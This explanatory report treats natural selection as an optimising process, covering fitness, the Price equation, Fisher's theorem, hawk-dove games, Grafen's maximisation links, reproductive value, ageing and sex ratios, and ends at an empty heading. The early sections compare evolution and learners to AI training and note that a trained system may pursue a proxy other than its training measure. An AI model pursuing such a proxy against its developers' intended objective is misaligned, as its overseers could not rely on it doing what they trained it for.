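# Evolution as an optimising process: time horizon, access to information, and the proxies that organisms pursue

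## What does it mean to call evolution an optimising process?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms to survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Biologists often describe it as an optimising process because many rounds of selection produce eyes, wings and immune systems that look like the work of a designer. An optimising process, in this loose sense, is one whose steps tend to increase some measure, which for selection is reproductive success.

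Animals also improve within a single life. A young rat learns where the grain is and which foods make it ill, guided by signals such as hunger, nausea, pain and pleasure. None of these signals is a count of descendants. Biologists have long asked how evolution, the slow process that shapes the animal, relates to learning, the fast process that runs inside it. AI researchers have recently become interested too, because a system scored by one measure during training may end up pursuing another.

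### Heritable variation and differential reproduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. After enough generations, most of the population has long legs. The proportion of long-legged wolves rises only because some parents leave more pups than others, and the process involves no foresight or goal.

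The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument in 1970 to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that the last condition is slightly wrong. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and that height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. So the trait has to be heritable rather than fitness itself, as Lewontin's later versions say. The philosopher Samir Okasha added that the parents that have many young must also be parents whose young resemble them. If the long-legged wolves that breed most happen to have short-legged pups, long legs may not spread.

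A single round of selection changes little, but Darwin argued that a great many rounds could turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye through a series of small gains in sensitivity. On this account, each intermediate form spread because it helped its bearers at the time, not because it would lead to an eye.

Gene variants, or alleles, last through all these rounds. According to LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of selection, individuals are temporary, and so are their combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up every generation. The chapter quotes the example of Socrates, who may have left many children. His genotype died with him, but some of his alleles may still exist. The mathematics therefore usually tracks the frequency of an allele rather than the fate of any one animal.

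### Fitness and the selection coefficient

Fitness is how much a type of organism or gene is expected to contribute to later generations, compared with its rivals.

Defining fitness as the expected number of offspring answers an old complaint about Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are simply those that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. Just as a fragile glass may never break, a very fit animal may be killed by lightning before it breeds. The fitter type tends to leave more offspring, but doesn't always.

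"Relative" matters because a type's share of the population depends only on how its reproduction compares with that of other types. Biologists call an individual's expected number of offspring its absolute fitness. If one type leaves 101 offspring per individual and its rival leaves 100, its share grows exactly as fast as if the numbers were 1.01 and 1, even though the population grows much faster in the first case. Standard population genetics models therefore use relative fitness, which *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* describes as proportional to the expected fraction of the next generation that descends from a type.

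"Later generations" is the vaguest part, and a plain count of offspring can mislead in at least two ways. First, it ignores how fast organisms reproduce. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that each split into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every cell has the same number of offspring, yet after ten days one A cell has become 1,024 and one B cell has become 32. Second, it ignores how much the number of offspring varies. The encyclopedia's entry on fitness borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over ten generations the steady line grows to 1,024 descendants (the entry prints 512, which is one doubling short) and the variable line to only 243, because growth multiplies and a bad year reduces every later generation.

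The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional fitness advantage of one variant over another. If the rival has a relative fitness of 1, the variant has 1 + *s*. When *s* is 0.01, the variant leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that the rival leaves, a difference too small for a naturalist to notice by watching.

### How a one per cent advantage spreads

The simplest model uses haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Let *p* be the frequency of the favoured variant. In a population of *N* individuals, *pN* carry it and leave 1 + *s* offspring each, in relative terms, while the other (1 − *p*)*N* leave 1 each. The total is *N*(1 + *ps*), so the variant's frequency in the next generation is

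*p′* = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *ps*).

If *s* = 0.01 and *p* starts at 0.01, the frequency one generation later is 0.0101 / 1.0001, or about 1.01%. This small change compounds because the rule multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by exactly 1 + *s* in every generation. To go from 1% to 99%, the odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801) / ln(1.01), or about 924, generations.

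The variant takes roughly 241 of those generations to get from 1% to 10% and another 221 to reach one half, and the second half of the rise mirrors the first. With a stronger advantage of *s* = 0.1, the whole rise takes about 96 generations. A weaker advantage of *s* = 0.001 also works, but takes about 9,200. A span of 924 generations is two and a half years for a virus that copies itself daily and about 23,000 years for a species that breeds at age 25.

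Real coefficients can be far larger. LibreTexts gives the case of a macaque with SHIV, a monkey virus that carries an enzyme gene from HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal a drug against that enzyme. The amount of virus in its blood fell, which suggests that the original strain now had an absolute fitness below one. A resistant mutant that was undetectable in week 13 made up about 65% of the virus by week 16 and had replaced the original strain by week 20. The chapter puts the effective population at 150,000 and the generation time at about a day. If a single resistant copy existed when treatment began, the haploid rule gives an *s* of about 0.56, which means each resistant virus left about 56% more copies than a virus of the original strain. That figure depends on the assumed starting date, but no plausible date would bring it near one per cent.

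The rule also leaves out genetic drift, which is change in gene frequencies caused by chance. Drift can eliminate even an advantageous variant. A teaching simulation from the University of Delaware shows that drift matters more when the population or *s* is smaller. The figure of 924 generations applies to a variant that already exists in many copies in a large population and whose advantage stays constant. A new mutation in a single animal is much more likely to be lost.

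### Inclusive fitness

Because relatives share many genes, copies of an animal's genes reach the next generation through its relatives' offspring as well as its own, and the animal can affect how many offspring its relatives have. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts both an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. In the notation of Frank (2013), the inclusive fitness of an act is *rB* − *C*, where *C* is the reproduction the actor gives up, *B* is the reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness.

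On average, *r* is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If an act leaves the actor with one fewer offspring and a sibling with three more, the net effect is 3/2 − 1, a gain of one half. The same act towards a cousin gives 3/8 − 1, which is a loss. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the gain equals the loss.

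People use the term "inclusive fitness" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives a simplified version that adds up all the offspring of an individual's kin, weighted by relatedness. On that version, an animal with fertile sisters scores well even if it did nothing to help them. Frank's version counts only the changes that the actor's behaviour caused, and it is better for working out which behaviours will spread.

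### What "evolution wants" is shorthand for

Writers on evolution, including biologists, easily slip into saying that evolution wants animals to eat, or designed them to breed. Darwin's own wording raised the same problem. According to Nautilus' *Why Natural Selection Became Darwin's Fittest Metaphor*, Wallace complained to him that the word "selection" encouraged readers to picture nature as an intelligent designer that plans ahead. Darwin conceded the point but kept the word. In the 1861 edition of the *Origin* (available at Darwin Online), he called "natural selection" a misnomer if taken literally, compared it with the chemists' talk of "elective affinities", and judged such expressions "almost necessary for brevity". He added that by Nature he meant only the combined action of many natural laws.

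"Evolution wants animals to eat" is shorthand for a statement about the past. Among the ancestors of living animals, heritable variants that led an animal to eat when its reserves ran low left more copies than rival variants, so living animals carry them. Anyone who uses such shorthand should be able to give the full statement. The familiar phrase "evolution wants the species to survive" has no obvious translation of this kind, because a variant can spread through a species while making its extinction more likely.

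An engineer who optimises a bridge first writes down a measure and then searches for designs that do well on it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) notes that nobody defines the fitness function in nature; it emerges from the survival and reproduction of whatever copies itself. Selection also fails to maximise fitness in several well-understood situations, but it resembles a search closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

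### The outer process and the inner learner

Natural selection changes which genomes a population contains across generations. An animal mostly keeps the genome it started with, but its behaviour can change during its life, and in many species learning changes it a great deal. This report calls the two levels the outer process and the inner learner. The outer process shapes a learner from outside, as natural selection or the training of a neural network does. The inner learner is the organism or network being shaped, if it learns or plans for itself. The AI literature uses other names for the same pair. On LessWrong, a forum where much of that discussion takes place, natural selection is called a "base optimizer" and human beings are called its "mesa-optimizers".

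Reward, the signal from which an inner learner learns during its life, links the levels. Abrantes and colleagues, who work on computer simulations, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal adjusts its behaviour to get more pleasure and less pain. In the outer loop, selection and mutation alter, among other things, what the next generation finds pleasant or painful. They call a reward function aligned with evolution when an animal that maximises the reward also maximises its fitness. Selection pushes rewards towards alignment, but slowly, and what it takes to succeed changes as competitors evolve too. This framework is a model, not a measurement of real animals, but it separates the two loops, which ordinary talk about instincts and drives conflates.

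Hunger shows how these parts fit together. When a rat's energy reserves fall, it gets hungry, a state it will work to end. It explores, finds grain behind a shed, and eats until the hunger stops. The next day it goes to the shed sooner. The relief and the taste are the reward, and the rat learns only from these. Food is the proxy. A proxy is something a learner pursues or avoids that was correlated with fitness, or with another outer objective, in the environment where the learner was shaped. Rats that ate when their reserves were low left more descendants than rats that did not, so a reward for eating spread without any rat needing to know that eating affects reproduction. Animals can keep pursuing a proxy when it no longer contributes to reproduction. A neutered cat still gets hungry and still learns the sound of a food tin, although eating cannot help it have kittens.

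### Horizon, data access and proxies

Three comparisons between the outer process and the inner learner organise the rest of the subject.

The horizon of a process is how long after an action its consequences can still affect the score the process uses. If a mother's choice of nest site changes how many grandchildren she has, that difference shows up in gene frequencies even if she is dead by then. Her own learning can use only what she feels while she is alive, and much of it uses what she feels within seconds or hours of acting.

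Data access means which facts about the world a process can respond to. Selection can respond to facts that no animal can sense. For example, a tasteless poison that slightly lowers fertility affects gene frequencies even if no animal can detect it. But selection responds only through births and deaths, while an animal that learns can use the details of what it did, what it saw and what happened next.

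The last comparison concerns why selection would build in a liking for food, warmth or sex instead of a wish for descendants, and how well these proxies track fitness. A proxy can be reliable for a million years in one environment and fail within a generation in another. Whether it fails depends on which things occurred together in the old environment. An animal that learns from the proxy has no separate record of fitness to check it against.

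## When does natural selection maximise fitness, and when does it fail to?

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that natural selection maximises fitness, and some textbooks state this as a premise. Most population geneticists, who model how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch traces part of the disagreement to the word "maximise", which biologists use for four different claims. The first two are that selection pushes a population's average fitness upwards, and that the population stops changing only when that average is at a maximum. The other two are that selection pushes individual organisms towards the best behaviour open to them, and that the population stops changing only when all of them have adopted it. Birch's *Fitness Maximization* (2017) argues that none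 of these claims entails any other.

### The Price equation

Much of the formal argument starts from an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of any trait, *z*, over one generation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z̄* is the population's average for the trait, *w* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Multiplying by *w* makes parents with many offspring count for more. This term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their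 parents, such as mutation.

In a simplified example, four wolves reproduce and each pup has only one parent. Two wolves have legs 60 cm long and leave one pup each. The other two have legs 70 cm long and leave three pups each. The average leg length is 65 cm and the average number of pups is 2. The covariance between leg length and number of pups is 5, and dividing it by the average number of pups gives a selection term of 2.5 cm. If every pup grows legs exactly as long as its parent's, the next generation averages 67.5 cm. If the pups of the long-legged wolves grow legs 2 cm shorter than their parents', the second term is −1.5 cm and the average rises by only 1 cm. If their legs are 4 cm shorter, the average falls by 0.5 cm, even though long-legged wolves leave three times as many pups.

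The equation is true of any population because it is an accounting identity. *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) describes it as a way to separate the effect of selection from that of the environment, not to predict either. Anyone who knows enough about the wolves to fill in both terms could measure the pups directly. The equation does not imply that legs will approach the best length for running.

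### What Fisher's theorem claims

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance term then becomes the variance of fitness, and the second term disappears if offspring inherit their parent's fitness exactly. In that case, average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average. Among the four wolves, the variance is 1 and the average is 2, so average fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5 pups. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives this result and notes that the rise is certain only if mutation is very rare.

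In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He stated that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection can never make a population less fit. Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, pictured populations climbing hills in a landscape whose height is average fitness, and early readers thought Fisher had proved that populations climb by the steepest route. Some papers still present the theorem as a claim about the whole rise in average fitness, including *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021).

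Fisher rejected Wright's reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which average fitness falls. In 1972 Price worked out how Fisher could have believed both things: the theorem concerns only part of the change. Fisher gave each allele an "average effect", which is roughly the change in fitness that would follow from giving a randomly chosen individual one more copy of it. He then asked how much average fitness would change if the alleles changed in frequency while their average effects stayed the same. In a model with separate generations, the answer is

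Δ<sub>F</sub>*W̄* = σ²<sub>A</sub> / *W̄*,

where *W̄* is average fitness and σ²<sub>A</sub>, the additive genetic variance, is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects. The equation holds exactly, but it leaves out any change in the effects themselves, which can be just as large. Relative fitness is the extreme case. Its average is 1 in every generation, so the rest of the change must cancel Fisher's term completely, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows.

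Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether Fisher's partial change is the part that selection causes. Alan Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends this view as a simple and robust intuition that Fisher explained badly. Birch replies that selection alters gene frequencies, which often changes each allele's effect on fitness, so selection also causes some of the change that Fisher set aside. Samir Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch thinks this makes the claim empty wherever an allele's effect depends on gene frequencies, because selection cannot act there without changing the environment. Birch seems right on this point. A simple game shows how much the partial change and the total change can differ.

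### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous, pairs of animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

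| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of only doves, the average payoff is 1. A single hawk born among them wins 2 in every contest, so hawks spread. Once a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3*p* and a dove averages 1 − *p*. Hawks do better when *p* is below one half and doves do better when it is above, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, where everyone averages 0.5. The average payoff across the population is 1 − 2*p*², which falls as hawks increase, so selection alone, with no mutation or bad luck, has halved it from 1 to 0.5.

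Fisher's theorem still holds. Suppose every animal leaves ten offspring plus its payoff, offspring copy their parent's type, and 10% of the population are hawks. Hawks then leave 11.7 offspring, doves leave 10.9, and the average is 10.98. A generation later, about 10.7% are hawks. Had each type's payoff stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.0052, which is exactly the variance in offspring number divided by the mean. But both types now meet more hawks, so the average falls by 0.0027.

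Even so, no animal in the settled population could do better by switching between hawk and dove while the others stayed as they were. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts it as a meaningful kind of individual maximisation, although it can leave the population's average fitness low. Conversely, Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point to coordination games in which average fitness is as high as it can be but one type of player would do better at a different equilibrium.

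### Grafen's maximising individual

Since 1999, in a project he calls formal Darwinism, Grafen has tried to give a mathematical basis to ecologists' habit of treating an animal as an agent that tries to maximise its fitness. He sets a version of the Price equation that assumes unbiased inheritance alongside an "optimisation programme", a tool that economists use to describe rational choice. The programme consists of a set of possible phenotypes (body forms or behaviours) and a quantity, the maximand, that each phenotype yields. An individual acts optimally if no phenotype in the set would yield more.

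In 2002 Grafen proved four links between natural selection and optimisation, taking expected relative fitness as the quantity to be maximised. First, if every individual acts optimally, selection has no differences to act on and no available phenotype would spread if it appeared. Second, if all individuals fall equally short of the optimum, selection still has no differences to act on, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. Third, if some individuals do better than others, every gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with success. Fourth, if selection has no differences to act on and no available phenotype would spread, every individual is acting optimally. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness as the quantity to be maximised. He later wrote that they support a "very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

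Sickle-cell anaemia shows why critics think this goes too far. One copy of the sickle allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with no copies have a fitness of 0.8, those with one copy 1, and those with two copies 0.2. With random mating, gene frequencies stop changing when a fifth of the alleles are sickle alleles. By then 64% of people have no copies, 32% have one and 4% have two, so only about a third of the population has the best phenotype. If everyone instead starts with exactly one copy, everyone has the best phenotype, and by Grafen's definitions there is no scope for selection. Yet in the next generation a quarter have no copies and a quarter have two, and average fitness drops from 1 to 0.75.

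Birch concludes that the state Grafen's links equate with optimality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable population. Grafen's theorems remain true in both cases, partly because he counts hypothetical genes when judging whether selection has anything to act on. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, an imaginary gene that protected against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease would spread. Grafen raised such cases himself and conceded that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". The links also don't establish whether improvements accumulate. If types in a population beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, they can keep replacing one another indefinitely without getting closer to an optimum.

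### Inclusive fitness as an approximation

Using inclusive fitness as the maximand means crediting each gain or loss in reproduction to the animal that caused it. This works only if the effects add up and each depends on the actor alone. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) uses alarm calls to show how this can fail. An animal that gives alarm calls reveals its position to predators, so it may gain less from the calls of others. The benefit of a call then depends on the recipient's genes as well as the caller's.

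The problem nearly disappears if selection acts on very small differences. If animals call with probability *q* and mutants call with probability *q* + δ, the direct effects of the extra calling are proportional to δ, while the interaction that causes the problem is proportional to δ². When δ is 0.01, the interaction is on the order of a hundred times smaller than the direct effects. Hamilton thought that complex adaptations arise through many small changes of this kind. If he was right, inclusive fitness gives a stable standard for what counts as an improvement along the way. But Birch doubts that anyone can assume selection will produce a long run of improvements in a particular population.

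Grafen and others who defend maximisation have moved towards this position. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof of maximisation faces technical difficulties and defend the concept for its usefulness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, also treat maximisation as an approximation. They argue that organisms can appear to maximise something only if they control it and selection favours genes that increase it.

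Wild and West apply these conditions to a rival measure from the biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who count all of an animal's own offspring, including those produced with help from others, as well as its effects on relatives. Suppose an allele makes animals give up 2 offspring each so that their full siblings gain 3. The rival measure counts both the help an altruist gives and the help it receives, giving a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. Counting each extra offspring only once gives a net loss, 3/2 − 2 = −1/2, and population genetics also predicts that the allele will decline. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed a correction for the double counting, but Wild and West argue that it gives their measure no advantage over Hamilton's.

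### Further obstacles

Grafen's links between natural selection and optimisation hold for any set of phenotypes, however poor. Real populations may lack the variation that a good design needs. Longer legs cannot spread among wolves if no wolf is born with genes for them, and the way a body develops may rule out some forms. Genetic drift can also remove a useful variant while it is rare.

Traits also don't evolve one at a time. The sickle allele affects both malaria and anaemia, so selection cannot spread the protection without spreading the disease. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a harmful one can spread alongside a useful neighbour. Sexual reproduction can break up the best combinations of genes, even when each combination has a constant fitness. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness declines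 under selection and the population settles far from any fitness peak.

A population can also get stuck with a combination of genes that is not the fittest available. Suppose the common combination of two genes has a fitness of 1, changing either gene alone lowers it to 0.9, and changing both raises it to 1.2. Selection removes the single mutants before most of them can acquire the second change. An engineer could accept a temporary loss to reach the better design, but selection acts on current differences in reproduction.

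Given enough time, a population may overcome some of these barriers. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. For example, a new mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move the population on from the sickle-cell equilibrium. Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. His argument requires suitable mutations to occur and the same kind of selection to continue throughout the slow transitions. If the climate, predators or parasites change first, the population may never reach that equilibrium.

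### Optimality models and their critics

Ecologists work around most of this genetics with a method that Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith described in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). The biologist lists the choices open to the animal, picks a quantity that should track fitness (the "currency"), states the constraints, calculates the best choice, and compares it with what animals do.

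Suppose a bird gathers insects and carries them to its nest. The first insect takes 1 minute to catch, the second 2 minutes, the third 3, and so on, because the insects already in its beak make hunting harder. The choice is how many to collect before flying home. The currency is insects delivered per minute, on the assumption that better-fed chicks survive more often. The constraints are the flight time and the slowing rate of capture. If the round trip takes 5 minutes, the bird does best with three insects, which take 11 minutes including the flight and give 0.273 per minute, against 0.250 for two and 0.267 for four. If the trip takes 12 minutes, the best load is five. An observer can test the model by counting the insects that birds bring back from near and far. If they carry three from both places, some part of the model is wrong. Perhaps the birds are saving energy rather than time, or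 the far site has more predators.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, criticised that freedom to revise. They accused their colleagues of dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing an adaptive story for each, and replacing any story that failed with another of the same kind. They argued that some traits have no function of their own, and compared them to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorated the spandrels, but no architect put them there to hold the decoration. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the human chin may similarly be a by-product of how different parts of the jaw grow. They wanted biologists to seriously consider such explanations, along with chance and constraints on development.

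Defenders of optimality models answered that researchers who test a model aren't testing whether nature optimises. They assume an optimum and test the model's particular choices, currency and constraints. A model that predicts three insects from one site and five from another is also easier to prove wrong than a story told after the fact. This is a good defence of the method, provided that researchers report the models that fail and don't adjust the currency until something fits. It doesn't show that most traits are close to optimal. Birch separates the decision to study complex adaptations from the claim that selection usually produces optimal ones, and a biologist can do the first without believing the second. Researchers who ignore the genetic details are making the "phenotypic gambit", which Birch describes as an opening bet that often turns out to be wrong.

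### Does selection produce maximisers?

Okasha and Paternotte also see ecologists who assume maximisation as betting that cases like sickle-cell anaemia are rare, or that selection eventually overcomes them. The success of the ecologists' research gives some reason to think they are right, but Grafen's theorems add nothing to that justification, since they would hold just as well in a world where genetic constraints prevented most good designs from evolving.

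Birch agrees that theory alone supports no universal principle of maximisation, but he gives more weight to the special cases in which fitness is maximised. If fitness reaches a maximum only under rare conditions, a trait that looks close to optimal is a clue that those conditions once held. Biologists could identify the conditions, such as a particular mating system or a long period of stable selection, and look for evidence of them in the population's past.

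Alger, Lehmann and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, asked what goal, if any, individuals would appear to pursue in a population that no mutant can invade. In their model, animals live in local groups and affect one another's payoffs. They found no simple goal that fits every case, because a mutant's success depends on what happens to its descendants over many generations. When selection is weak, individuals behave as if they were maximising a mixture of their own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and their advantage over their neighbours. This result is more favourable to the idea of a maximising animal than Okasha's or Birch's arguments, but it holds only under weak selection, and the goal is more complicated than having many offspring.

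We can therefore safely call natural selection an optimising process in a local sense. In each generation, it tends to increase the share of heritable variants whose carriers reproduce more than their rivals in the current population. If useful mutations keep appearing and selection favours the same kind of change for long enough, the small gains can add up to an eye. Successive gains over rivals can also lead to a population of hawks and doves in which everyone does half as well as before.

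## Over what time horizon does selection work?

Natural selection can favour a trait whose benefit comes decades later, even though it acts only on current differences in reproduction. Some bamboos, for example, grow for decades, flower once, set seed and die. Suppose a heritable variant makes young bamboos grow deeper roots, whose only effect is a heavier crop of seed 60 years later. The roots don't affect how common the variant is until year 60, when its carriers leave more seed than their rivals and the variant spreads. This requires no foresight, because selection acts after the plants have produced their seed. A young bamboo grows deep roots today because deep roots led to more seed in earlier generations.

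A consequence can therefore affect gene frequencies after any delay, provided that it differs between carriers of a variant and carriers of rival variants, and that both kinds of carrier still exist when it arrives. But long delays slow selection. A one per cent advantage takes 924 generations to spread, which is about 55,000 years at 60 years per generation, and the climate may change in that time.

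### Reproductive value and later births

A late birth can count for less than an early one. To compare them, biologists use reproductive value, which Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s. It is the average contribution that individuals of a given age make to the ancestry of future generations. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision* is about how young nematode worms choose whether to enter a dormant stage. It explains why counting distant descendants is a better measure than counting children. A worm's children contribute more or less depending on their age, condition and access to food, as well as their number. After enough generations, the differences in age, condition and food average out.

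Fisher's formula multiplies the value of a birth at age *a* by e<sup>−*ra*</sup>, where *r* is now the growth rate of the population rather than relatedness. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year, and a woman has one daughter at 20 and another at 40. The population is e<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.49, times as large at the second birth as at the first. The second daughter makes up a smaller share of it, so her birth counts for e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.67, times as much as the first. In a population of constant size the two births count equally, and in a shrinking one the later birth counts for more.

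The mother must also survive to 40. If *l*(*a*) is the fraction of newborns that reach age *a*, an extra birth to every mother of that age has weight *l*(*a*)e<sup>−*ra*</sup>.

*Defining fitness in an uncertain world* points out that Fisher's verbal definition of reproductive value disagrees with his formula. The formula gives a 40-year-old the same value in 1930 as in 1958. But if the population grew between those dates, the 40-year-old in 1958 would on average supply a smaller share of future ancestry. The discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between people of different ages at the same date, which the theory of ageing relies on.

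### Why selection weakens with age

The table follows 100 newborn females in an invented species. Each survivor has one daughter at age one, two at age two and two at age three. Together they leave 40 + 40 + 20 = 100 daughters, so the population stays the same size and the growth discount disappears.

| Age | Survivors | Daughters each | Reproductive value just before breeding | Daughters lost if all carriers die just before breeding |
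|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A two-year-old will have, on average, three times as many future daughters as a newborn, because she has already survived the dangerous early years. But a mutation that kills its carriers at two reduces their average number of daughters by less than one that kills them at birth, since most carriers would have died before two anyway. A mutation that kills them at four does not reduce that number at all, so selection does not remove it.

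W. D. Hamilton, who also introduced inclusive fitness, worked out the general case. The effect on fitness of a small change in the death rate at age *a* is proportional to all the reproduction still to come after that age:

*s*(*a*) = (1/*T*) ∫<sub>*a*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *l*(*x*)*b*(*x*)e<sup>−*rx*</sup> d*x*

Here *b*(*x*) is fertility at age *x* and *T* is the length of a generation. The integral stays at its maximum until reproduction begins and then falls. In *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966), Hamilton concluded that an effect of a given form matters at least as much at an earlier age as at a later one, and that this holds for any conceivable organism.

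Biologists have proposed two ways in which weak selection at late ages leads to ageing. Peter Medawar argued that harmful mutations accumulate if they act late enough. J. B. S. Haldane had already suggested that this is why hardening of the arteries and other diseases of old age are common. George Williams added that some mutations help the young and harm the old. In the table, a mutation that raises fertility at age one from 1 to 1.6 adds 24 daughters. If it also kills every carrier just before the last breeding season, it removes only 20, so it still spreads.

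On both accounts, ageing is a side effect that benefits nobody. August Weismann had proposed in 1881 that selection favoured ageing because worn-out individuals harm the species by taking the place of sound ones. According to *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (Giaimo, 2021), later biologists rejected this idea mainly because it relied on selection between groups.

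Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, calculated the strength of selection at each age from data on the lives of 1,111 female fruit flies. Selection on survival stayed at its maximum until the flies began to reproduce, then fell to almost nothing. In large laboratory populations, the death rate of very old flies stops rising, which at first seemed to refute Hamilton's theory. Rose and colleagues argue that selection at those ages is weaker than genetic drift, so it can't make death rates differ from one late age to the next. Other researchers proposed that the frail flies had died earlier and left only the robust ones, but Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which varying conditions changed death rates too little to support that explanation. The best support for Hamilton's theory is that researchers can speed up or slow down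 ageing in laboratory populations by changing the ages at which reproduction counts.

Hamilton's claim about every conceivable organism was too strong. Giaimo notes that some species don't appear to age and that other measures of selection don't always decline with age. For example, a mutation that cuts the death rate by a tenth prevents more deaths among the old than among the young, because the old have a higher death rate, so its benefit to fitness can increase with age over part of life. Survival after the last birth can also affect fitness if it helps relatives, as when a grandmother feeds her grandchildren.

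### Sex ratios and grandchildren

Counting offspring can't explain why so many species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers, because a mother with four sons has as many offspring as a mother with four daughters. *The rarer-sex effect* (Gardner, 2023) recounts how Darwin proposed an explanation in 1871 but dropped it from later editions, saying it was safer to leave the problem for the future.

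In 1883 Karl Düsing counted grandchildren to explain much of why males and females tend to be equally common. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females has 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. A mother of four sons can then expect 8 grandchildren, and a mother of four daughters can expect 12. Variants that lead to more daughters therefore spread until the sexes are equally common. If females are in excess, variants that lead to more sons spread instead. The advantage appears only when the grandchildren are born, one generation after the mother has produced her sons and daughters.

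Even counting grandchildren can be misleading when a population is growing. John Cobb, a solicitor who published on the problem in 1914, considered a society in which men marry women two years younger than themselves. If the population grows by 2% a year, each man chooses from e<sup>0.04</sup>, or 1.04, times as many women as were born in his own year. Men therefore have 4% more children on average than women do, which seems to favour sons. But men are also two years older than women when their children are born, so each of a man's children counts for e<sup>−0.04</sup>, or 0.96, as much, which exactly cancels the advantage.

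Fisher gave the argument its best-known form in 1930. Each sex supplies half the ancestry of all later generations, so a generation's sons have the same total reproductive value as its daughters. He concluded that parents evolve to invest equal amounts in the two sexes. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the population should produce two daughters for every son. Gardner adds that equal investment is stable only if a little more investment in sons brings the same return as a little more in daughters. This condition may not hold in many birds and mammals.

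### Good years and bad years

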